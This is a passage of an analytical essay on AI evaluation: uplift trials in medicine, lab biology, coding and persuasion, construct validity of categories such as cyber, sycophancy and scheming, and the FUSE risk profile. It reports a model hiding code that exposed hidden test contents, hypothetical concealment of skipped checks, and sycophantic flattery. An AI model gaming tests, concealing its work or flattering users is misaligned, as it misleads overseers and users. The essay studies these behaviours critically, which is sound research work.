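Alone, the models found a relevant condition about 95% of the time. But the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, so the models gave their users negative uplift on this task. They gave no detectable uplift in choosing a course of action, where the groups didn't differ significantly.

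The models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But even when a model of any age is "tested alone", a tester decides what to put in the prompt, and the tester usually knows what matters. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, they gave them the complete scenario, which doctors had written. The 95% is therefore close to what users would get from the model if they could describe a case as well as a doctor.

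### Carrying it out in a laboratory

Users who get good instructions may still be unable to follow them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

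The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher rate.

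Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, far higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is weak evidence that models make no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect.

The group with models did slightly better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, that group had completed more at 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all the tasks using a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a credible interval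 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether the models gave uplift therefore depends partly on φ. They may well have helped novices get started and grow cells, but there's no sign that they helped them complete the whole sequence. A threshold about "making a virus" concerns the whole sequence, but someone worried about a group prepared to work for more than eight weeks might care more about how far the novices got.

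Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often produced wrong sequences for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Novices may also be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. An expert using the same models to answer a written benchmark question would not have to do any lab work and would have fewer of the other problems.

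Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, but the participants lacked software built to make the models easier to use. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Which outcome counts

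A model can greatly raise one measure of a user's work and barely raise another. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similar developer had done in the same calendar week a year earlier.

Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

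The likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes four days of coding and six days of review and other work that M can't speed up. If M makes the coding ten times faster, the release takes 6.4 days instead of ten, and the developer can publish about 56% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 67% more. Demirer and colleagues' estimates fit this pattern, in which the remaining human work limits output.

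The study wasn't a randomised trial. Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so just as a busy project began. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by checking that tools without AI had no such effect. It is harder to tell why app use stayed flat, because the new apps may be poor or people may not have found them yet. Still, "developers can write much more code using M" and "developers can publish much more software using M" clearly need separate evidence.

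Persuasion is unusual because the people who matter most, those being persuaded, are neither testers nor users. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants chat by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Their last experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

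Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Before costs, the AI is therefore worth an extra 14.7 pence per conversation to a charity that already has canvassers, and 21.3 pence to one that has none. So even when M works without a user's help, its uplift for whoever deploys it depends on their alternatives.

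The success condition must also specify when success is measured. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. In the earlier experiments on political issues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

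Background conditions also mattered. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Participants were also paid to have these conversations, and a campaign can't count on strangers to chat with its software for ten minutes.

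OpenAI once had a threshold that this sort of experiment could have tested. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the original Critical level for persuasion, which required content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. Raising donations by 21 pence in the pound is far from that. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), for reasons thezvi found unconvincing.

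### The case for measuring uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues think uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. They object that benchmarks leave out the long exchanges through which people get things done, and that people who rate outputs are judging them rather than using them. Red teaming ends when the model produces something harmful, and testers rarely ask what a person could have found without the model.

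They recommend at least three conditions: people alone with their usual tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the users contribute anything or merely pass on the model's work. From these results, a tester can calculate two ratios:

uplift = HAI / H

synergy = HAI / max(H, AI)

Here HAI is the performance of people with the AI, H is the performance of people alone, and AI is the performance of the model alone. In Bean and colleagues' study, both ratios are below 1 for identifying medical conditions, and synergy is below 0.4 for every model. The results would have been better if participants had given the model a full description and copied its answer.

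Vaccaro and colleagues complain that such studies are scarce and hard to compare, and their review of earlier work supports this. They list nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, of which four give no sample size and only one released its data. The ratios range from 0.94, for 15 teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5, for Claude Opus 4 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for that kind of planning, but a later report gave 1.5 for the same model.

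A ratio is easy to understand, but it can mislead. An increase from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5 and four extra successes per hundred people, while an increase from 50% to 90% gives a ratio of only 1.8 but forty extra successes. Ratios also don't always let people compare studies that use different measures, including subjective scores, although Vaccaro and colleagues say they do. Suppose judges grade plans from 1 to 5, and the average is 2 without M and 4 with it, a ratio of 2. If they had made the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1 and 3, and the ratio would be 3.

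If nobody succeeds without the AI, the ratio of assisted to unaided success rates is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. In a small trial, the lack of unaided successes could also be due to chance. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 76 will contain no successes about one time in five. A tester can avoid most of these problems by reporting both success rates along with the ratio.

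Testers also can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on the substitute predicts uplift on similar tasks. In their appendix, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25 between the two. That is a low bar, since it would leave about 94% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task unexplained.

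### What tests of the model alone can still do

Trials with people are slow, and models change quickly. Hong and colleagues' participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. The researchers published the results six months later.

Trials also have to be large if success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a success rate five times as high with the model as without it. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a tester would need about 45 people per group to detect that uplift, by a standard approximation. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, the tester would need about 440 people per group, each working in a laboratory for weeks.

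Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat such a trial for every new model. They suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating new models' uplift from their scores and running trials only as spot checks. Tests of the model alone could then be used to estimate what people can do with it, but only if someone has shown that the tests predict this.

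Bean and colleagues scored their three models on 236 medical exam questions that matched the scenarios, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the real results. However, three models of similar age are a poor basis for judging whether benchmarks can predict uplift across several generations of models.

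People may also get more out of language models with more practice than the four hours of training that Hong and colleagues gave everyone. Within the trial, though, participants who used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells. A safety threshold may also concern the most able users rather than typical ones. Five of the 76 people without models completed the core tasks, so some novices could already do so with only the internet. A group that could recruit and train the most able novices would care more about those five than about the average.

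Tests of the model alone are quick and can help bound the risk. If M gets basic facts about a procedure wrong even when experts question it, it probably won't guide a novice through the whole procedure. If M answers everything correctly, a cautious company can assume that users will get and can act on all of that help. This assumption will usually overstate the uplift, but that error may be acceptable when deciding on safeguards.

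Neither bound is strict. Bowen and colleagues point out that testers can't always bring out everything a model can do, so a poor result may reflect poor testing. A model can also help with a task it can't do itself. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial couldn't hold a pipette, but they may still have helped people grow cells. And skilled users can do better with M than M does alone, as the accountants did with their tax returns.

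Some proposed limits rely on measures even further from what users do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to set the limits using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is even less informative about uplift. But OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, a separate concern from what a malicious user could do with it.

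Testing a model without users makes the most sense when the claim is about what the model can do on its own. Suppose the claim is that Astra can break into well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step. A test in which it works alone, with realistic tools and access, tests that claim directly, because no user has to describe the problem well, recognise the right answer or carry it out. But a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires "automating", and that AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it can replace them. A company that tested only for unaided attacks could miss this danger.

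## Whether evaluation categories name one thing each

One tester has a model break into a server by itself, while another measures how much the model helps a human attacker. Both will probably report their results under "cyber". Researchers and developers also group tests under "reasoning", "sycophancy" and "deception", and they often give each category a single score, which encourages readers to treat all the tests in it as tests of one thing.

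### What could hold a category together

A model that does well on one test in a category may tend to do well on the others. The tests may depend on the same mechanism inside each model. Or they may address one practical concern, such as preventing break-ins.

A category may be unified in one of these ways but not the others. If reading and arithmetic scores rise together because some parents pay for tutors, the two skills needn't share a mechanism. Pupils use the same carrying procedure to add prices and to add times, but those who forget that an hour has 60 minutes will get only the prices right. In a class with many such pupils, scores on the two tests may hardly correlate. A home insurer counts both old wiring and blocked chimneys as fire hazards, although they start fires in different ways and a house with one needn't have the other.

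The difference matters when people draw conclusions beyond the tests they have run. If scores rise and fall together, a tester can use one to predict another. If the tests share a mechanism, a developer can expect one change to the model to affect the results of all of them. A shared practical concern supports neither inference, although a security officer can use it to decide which results to read.

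### Two cyber tests and two coding tests

Psychologists check whether tests measure the same construct by seeing whether scores on them correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives an example from mathematics. If scores on the MATH benchmark were no more closely related to scores on FrontierMath than to scores on a geography quiz, the MATH scores would be evidence of a general skill at benchmarks and not of mathematical ability.

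Suppose a tester gives four tests to the same 100 models. In Cyber A, the models look for flaws in source code, and in Cyber B, they try to break into a practice server. In the two coding tests, they write ordinary programs. Suppose the scores correlate as follows.

| | Cyber A | Cyber B | Coding A | Coding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cyber B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
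| Coding A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Coding B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 |

The two cyber tests fail on discriminant validity because each is more closely related to coding than to the other cyber test. Their correlation of 0.60 might, on its own, suggest that they measure one ability reasonably well. But a coding test accounts for 0.85², or 72%, of the variation in Cyber B scores, while Cyber A accounts for only 36%. Among models with the same average coding score, those that do better on one cyber test tend to do worse on the other.

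Random error in the cyber tests might explain part of this, since it would lower their correlation with each other more than their correlations with accurate coding tests. It couldn't explain the whole pattern, because tests with that much error couldn't correlate with anything at 0.85.

The cyber tests may still be worth running. An officer who wants to know whether a model can break into the kind of server used in Cyber B can run that test, whatever its scores correlate with. But the officer shouldn't take a good result on Cyber A as a sign of a "cyber ability" that will also show on Cyber B.

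### Looking for abilities behind the scores

With dozens of tests, nobody can judge a table of correlations by eye. Researchers use latent-factor models, which try to explain many scores by a few unobserved quantities called factors. The simplest version is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is the list of its levels on the factors, and e is the error specific to each test. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each test.

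If there is only one factor and scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the invented table, loadings of about 0.95 for the coding tests and 0.90 for the cyber tests reproduce every correlation except the one between the cyber tests, which is 0.60 in the table but predicted to be about 0.80. A separate cyber ability that helped with both tests would raise the prediction further, so these data don't support adding one.

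Researchers can specify the factors in advance, or derive them from the scores and name them afterwards. Kearns describes an early study of each kind. Burnell and colleagues (2023) derived three factors from the scores of 29 language models and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors fitted the scores less well than social scientists usually require, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the models' parameter counts.

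Ilić and Gignac (2024) chose their ability categories in advance from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben recommends as a starting point. When they grouped the tests by these categories, they couldn't acceptably fit the scores of 591 models. They did get an acceptable fit with a general factor that affected every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variation, plus a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. This counts against borrowing the human theory, though the leaderboard's tests weren't designed to measure those human abilities.

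Kearns suspected that such general factors mostly reflect the size of the models. Psychologists never had to control for this when testing people, who have no parameter count. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

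Kearns then compared four factor models. They either included the AI models' size as an influence on capabilities or left it out, and related capabilities to scores by either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. In the straight-line model without size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the curved model with size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor stood in for size.

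The other results don't support this conclusion. When the model included a curve but not size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as before. So the dominant factor disappeared when Kearns changed the shape of the relationship, whether or not the model included size. Including size gave better results on measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, but worse results on measures of fit alone.

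Kearns also tested how well the factors predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The factors also span the categories testers use. One factor strongly affected performance on counting objects, evaluating Boolean expressions and recommending films. Few people would group those tasks together, and it is hard to find a name for the factor that would help predict which other tasks it affects.

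### What correlations across models leave open

Correlations across models describe how models differ, which may reveal little about how any one of them works. Practised typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Similarly, developers who spend a lot on coding data may also spend a lot on security data. Their models would then do well on both kinds of test even if coding and security relied on separate mechanisms.

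Many models on public leaderboards are also variants of one another. A thousand variants of one model add little evidence about which abilities go together, because most of their strengths come from the same training. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only those with missing results. Kearns acknowledges that released models may not be a representative sample and that the analysis can't establish what causes the scores.

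An experiment could show more than either study. A developer could train a model only on ordinary coding problems and check whether its cyber scores also rise. If they did, the developer would know, without comparing hundreds of models, that the cyber tests depend on something that coding practice improves.

Voudouris and colleagues object that methods that infer difficulty only from scores also leave out any hypothesis about what makes a task difficult. Two tasks can have the same estimated difficulty but require quite different skills, and nobody can work out from the estimate how to write another equally hard task. Memory researchers can do better because they have a theory. For example, they expect people to find a list harder to recall when the distracting items are the same ones in a different order than when the order matches.

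The estimates also depend on which models take the test. A task that six of 12 models solve looks fairly hard. If the tester drops four of the models that failed, six of eight solve it, and it looks easier. Voudouris and colleagues object that a system's capability can't depend on which other systems someone happened to test. Testers can reduce this problem by estimating difficulties once, on a reference group, and reusing them for every later model. That makes later scores comparable, but it doesn't supply the missing hypothesis.

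A tester might hypothesize that cyberattacks become harder as they require more steps. To test this, the tester would lengthen the attack while keeping the code equally complex. If this lowered scores on several kinds of cyber tasks, the tasks would share a named demand that anyone could vary again. That would be a better reason to group them than correlated scores.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is, roughly, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers have measured it. Two testers can therefore both report a sycophancy rate while counting different behaviours.

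In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined models' internals to test whether two of these behaviours have a common source. The first, sycophantic agreement, occurs when a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, but answers 6 when asked neutrally. If the user claims 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine. The second, sycophantic praise, includes telling the user "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

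A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, but it fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both across the layers.

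The researchers then added each direction to the activations while the model was running. Pushing the model towards sycophantic agreement made it endorse more false claims, but hardly changed how often it praised the user or agreed with true claims. Pushing it towards praise hardly affected agreement. The same pattern appeared in models from two developers. So if a developer stops a model from endorsing false sums, the model may still flatter people as much as before.

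Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise into their examples and varied it independently of whether the user's claim was true. Their experiments therefore show that the behaviours can occur separately, but not how often they do in ordinary conversations. If the people who rate a model's answers like both flattery and agreement, training on their ratings could increase both. The two rates would then rise together across models, even though a developer could change one without the other.

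Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Google's Gemma 2 model 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to respond as someone who wants harmony, seeks approval or fears conflict. A judge given only the responses classified them correctly 57.8% of the time. Simple classifiers using the model's activations separated the motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

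This is weak evidence for three mechanisms, because the model was given three different instructions and its activations would probably reflect them however it produced its answers. Jain and colleagues also tried situations without the instructions, and a classifier still reached 96.7%. But those situations involved different kinds of pressure, so the classifier may have detected the situation rather than how the model came to agree.

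Their interventions suggest the modes have a lot in common. Adding a mode's own directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86% towards harmony and 40% towards conflict avoidance. However, removing those directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of wiping the whole layer. The detailed results describe largely shared attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text, although the abstract refers to distinct attention circuitry. The modes also share a dominant direction, which fits one general tendency to give in that varies with the situation.

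Whether sycophancy is one behaviour or several therefore depends on what someone wants to do. There is good evidence that a developer can change agreement and praise separately, but much less evidence that the three motives have separate remedies. Someone worried about the effect on users needs studies of how people perceive the responses. Batzner and colleagues point out that sycophancy research hasn't examined this, so nobody knows whether the five operationalisations match what users would consider fawning.

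### Deception and scheming

"Deception" can mean that a system's output leads someone to believe something false. It can also mean that the system produced the output in order to create a false belief, whether or not anyone believed it.

Suppose a tester has M repair 100 programs and report on its work. In ten runs, M makes an honest mistake in its report and the tester believes it. In eight others, M conceals that it skipped a check, and the tester believes the report in three of them. The deception rate is 13% if deception means causing a false belief, and 8% if it means trying to cause one. Only three runs count under both definitions. A company could lower the first figure by making M more accurate, without making it less inclined to conceal skipped checks.

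An effect is easier to observe, but it depends on the audience as well as the model. A more careful tester would have caught all eight concealments and several of the mistakes. The intentional definition is closer to what people fear, but testers can't observe an intention directly. They can adapt Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test by varying whether the user can verify the report. If M admits to skipping the check when the user can see a log but denies it when the user can't, an intention to mislead the user is a good explanation of the denial. If M reports in both cases that every check passed, it may just have learned to end reports that way.

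This evidence concerns what an output is directed at, but scheming requires more. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A test may provide evidence of one of these features without the others. A model that hides a mistake to avoid criticism acts covertly, but it may have no further goal. A model that openly refuses to be shut down may have a misaligned goal, but it isn't hiding it. If a tester counts both results as "scheming" and averages them, the score can be high even though no model covertly and strategically pursued a misaligned goal.

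Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theoretical framework. They want research on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

People who run these tests can fairly answer the complaint about anecdotes by pointing out that one well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can happen. If the behaviour is dangerous, that may be all a developer needs to act. When METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code that revealed the contents of hidden tests, it didn't need a second example to know that the model's scores were unsafe to take at face value.

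But a single case establishes that something happened only if the case is correctly described. Observers could agree that an ape had made certain signs and still disagree about whether it had produced a sentence. Likewise, a record of Sol's code establishes that the code was there and what it revealed, but not that Sol was hiding a lasting goal from its developers. One case also doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs or which conditions cause it. To find that out, testers need comparison conditions and a theory of scheming that predicts what they should see in each.

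The theory would also have to specify which tests belong in the category. A tester might predict, for example, that a model that conceals skipped checks will also conceal other rule-breaking when the incentives are similar, but will make no more honest mistakes than other models. If both predictions held, "concealment" would have convergent and discriminant validity, and could replace a broader category that mixes lies with errors.

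### A profile instead of a score

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, decline to give a category a single score. They define a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path from access to harm, and they measure three stages of that path:

- Knowledge is how well the model answers multiple-choice questions about science, including some about hazards.
- Defence is how well the service holds out against requests that escalate over several rounds.
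- Harm is how usable the model's output is when it complies, reported along with how often it doesn't comply.

They applied this to 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology. They say that adding the results would be meaningless because the units differ. Knowledge is on a logarithmic scale, defence is a mark out of 100, and non-compliance is a proportion. That reason is weak by itself, since a statistician could convert them all to a common scale. Deciding how much extra refusal would make up for extra knowledge is harder. Any total would depend on that decision and would hide which stage a developer needs to work on.

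Jin and colleagues do combine two of their numbers. They multiply the share of queries a model complies with by the average severity of its output, and the product has a clear meaning as the expected harm per query.

| Model | Complies | Severity when it complies | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |

The totals are almost equal, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied less often and gave more usable answers when it did. Jin and colleagues therefore report both components even when they also report the product of the two.

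The stages correlate only moderately across models: knowledge with defence at 0.56, knowledge with severity at 0.47, and defence with severity at 0.33. With 12 models, even 0.56 falls just short of statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one. Jin and colleagues sensibly call the stages non-redundant and not independent.

Their most striking contrast also shows that "defence" covers more than one thing. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly identical knowledge, but Claude scored 89.9 on defence and DeepSeek 60.2. However, Claude returned nothing in 67.8% of its turns, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked the exchange, and the scoring counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. In the scenarios where Claude always returned some text, its defence score was 69.4, so most of its lead disappeared. The filter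 may have removed the most dangerous scenarios, so 69.4 isn't a clean measure of the model either. But the 89.9 isn't a reliable guide for someone who plans to use the model without that filter.

The category "hazardous knowledge" has a problem with discriminant validity. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions deal with specific hazards, and most of the rest are ordinary science. Jin and colleagues report that those 304 questions rank the models in nearly the same order as the full set does (rank correlation 0.93), which they treat as support for using the full set. The correlation also means that the scores barely distinguish knowledge of hazards from knowledge of chemistry and biology, much as the invented cyber tests measured little besides coding.

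GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the responses for defence and harm. Its scores were about 24 points higher than those of three human experts for defence and about 18 points higher for harm, but it ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts, with closer agreement on defence. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

### Useful categories that aren't natural kinds

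A defender of headings like "cyber" can say that they were never meant to name one thing. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects a division in the world and not just our interests. Gold is a standard example, because what a chemist learns from one sample of pure gold holds for other samples. Weeds are not a natural kind, since they are plants that gardeners don't want, but gardeners would find it hard to do without the word.

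Freiesleben similarly argues for keeping capability words because they are useful. His defence is reasonable but incomplete, because he mentions describing, predicting and evaluating what models do, and each of these uses requires something different from a category.

If a heading only describes a practical concern, the tests under it need very little in common. A company can send every result about break-ins to its security team even if the tests don't correlate or share a mechanism.

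A single score can usefully combine separate abilities if each is weighted by its importance. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel, which don't have to rise together, and statisticians weight each by how much households spend on it. A cyber score could weight each test by, say, the damage that kind of attack causes. A plain average instead weights each kind of attack by how many tests the makers wrote for it. A government could use the weighted score to judge how much to worry, but not to predict how a model will do on a new kind of attack.

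A category is useful for prediction only if its tests correlate with each other, and more strongly than with anything else the tester could have measured. The invented cyber tests don't meet this standard, so their category can't be defended as useful for prediction.

A claim to have fixed a problem requires the most evidence. A gardener who finds that a spray kills dandelions can't assume it kills every weed, because weeds are grouped by being unwanted, which doesn't make them sensitive to the spray. A developer who trains a model to stop endorsing false sums would likewise have to measure how much it flatters users before claiming to have fixed its sycophancy.
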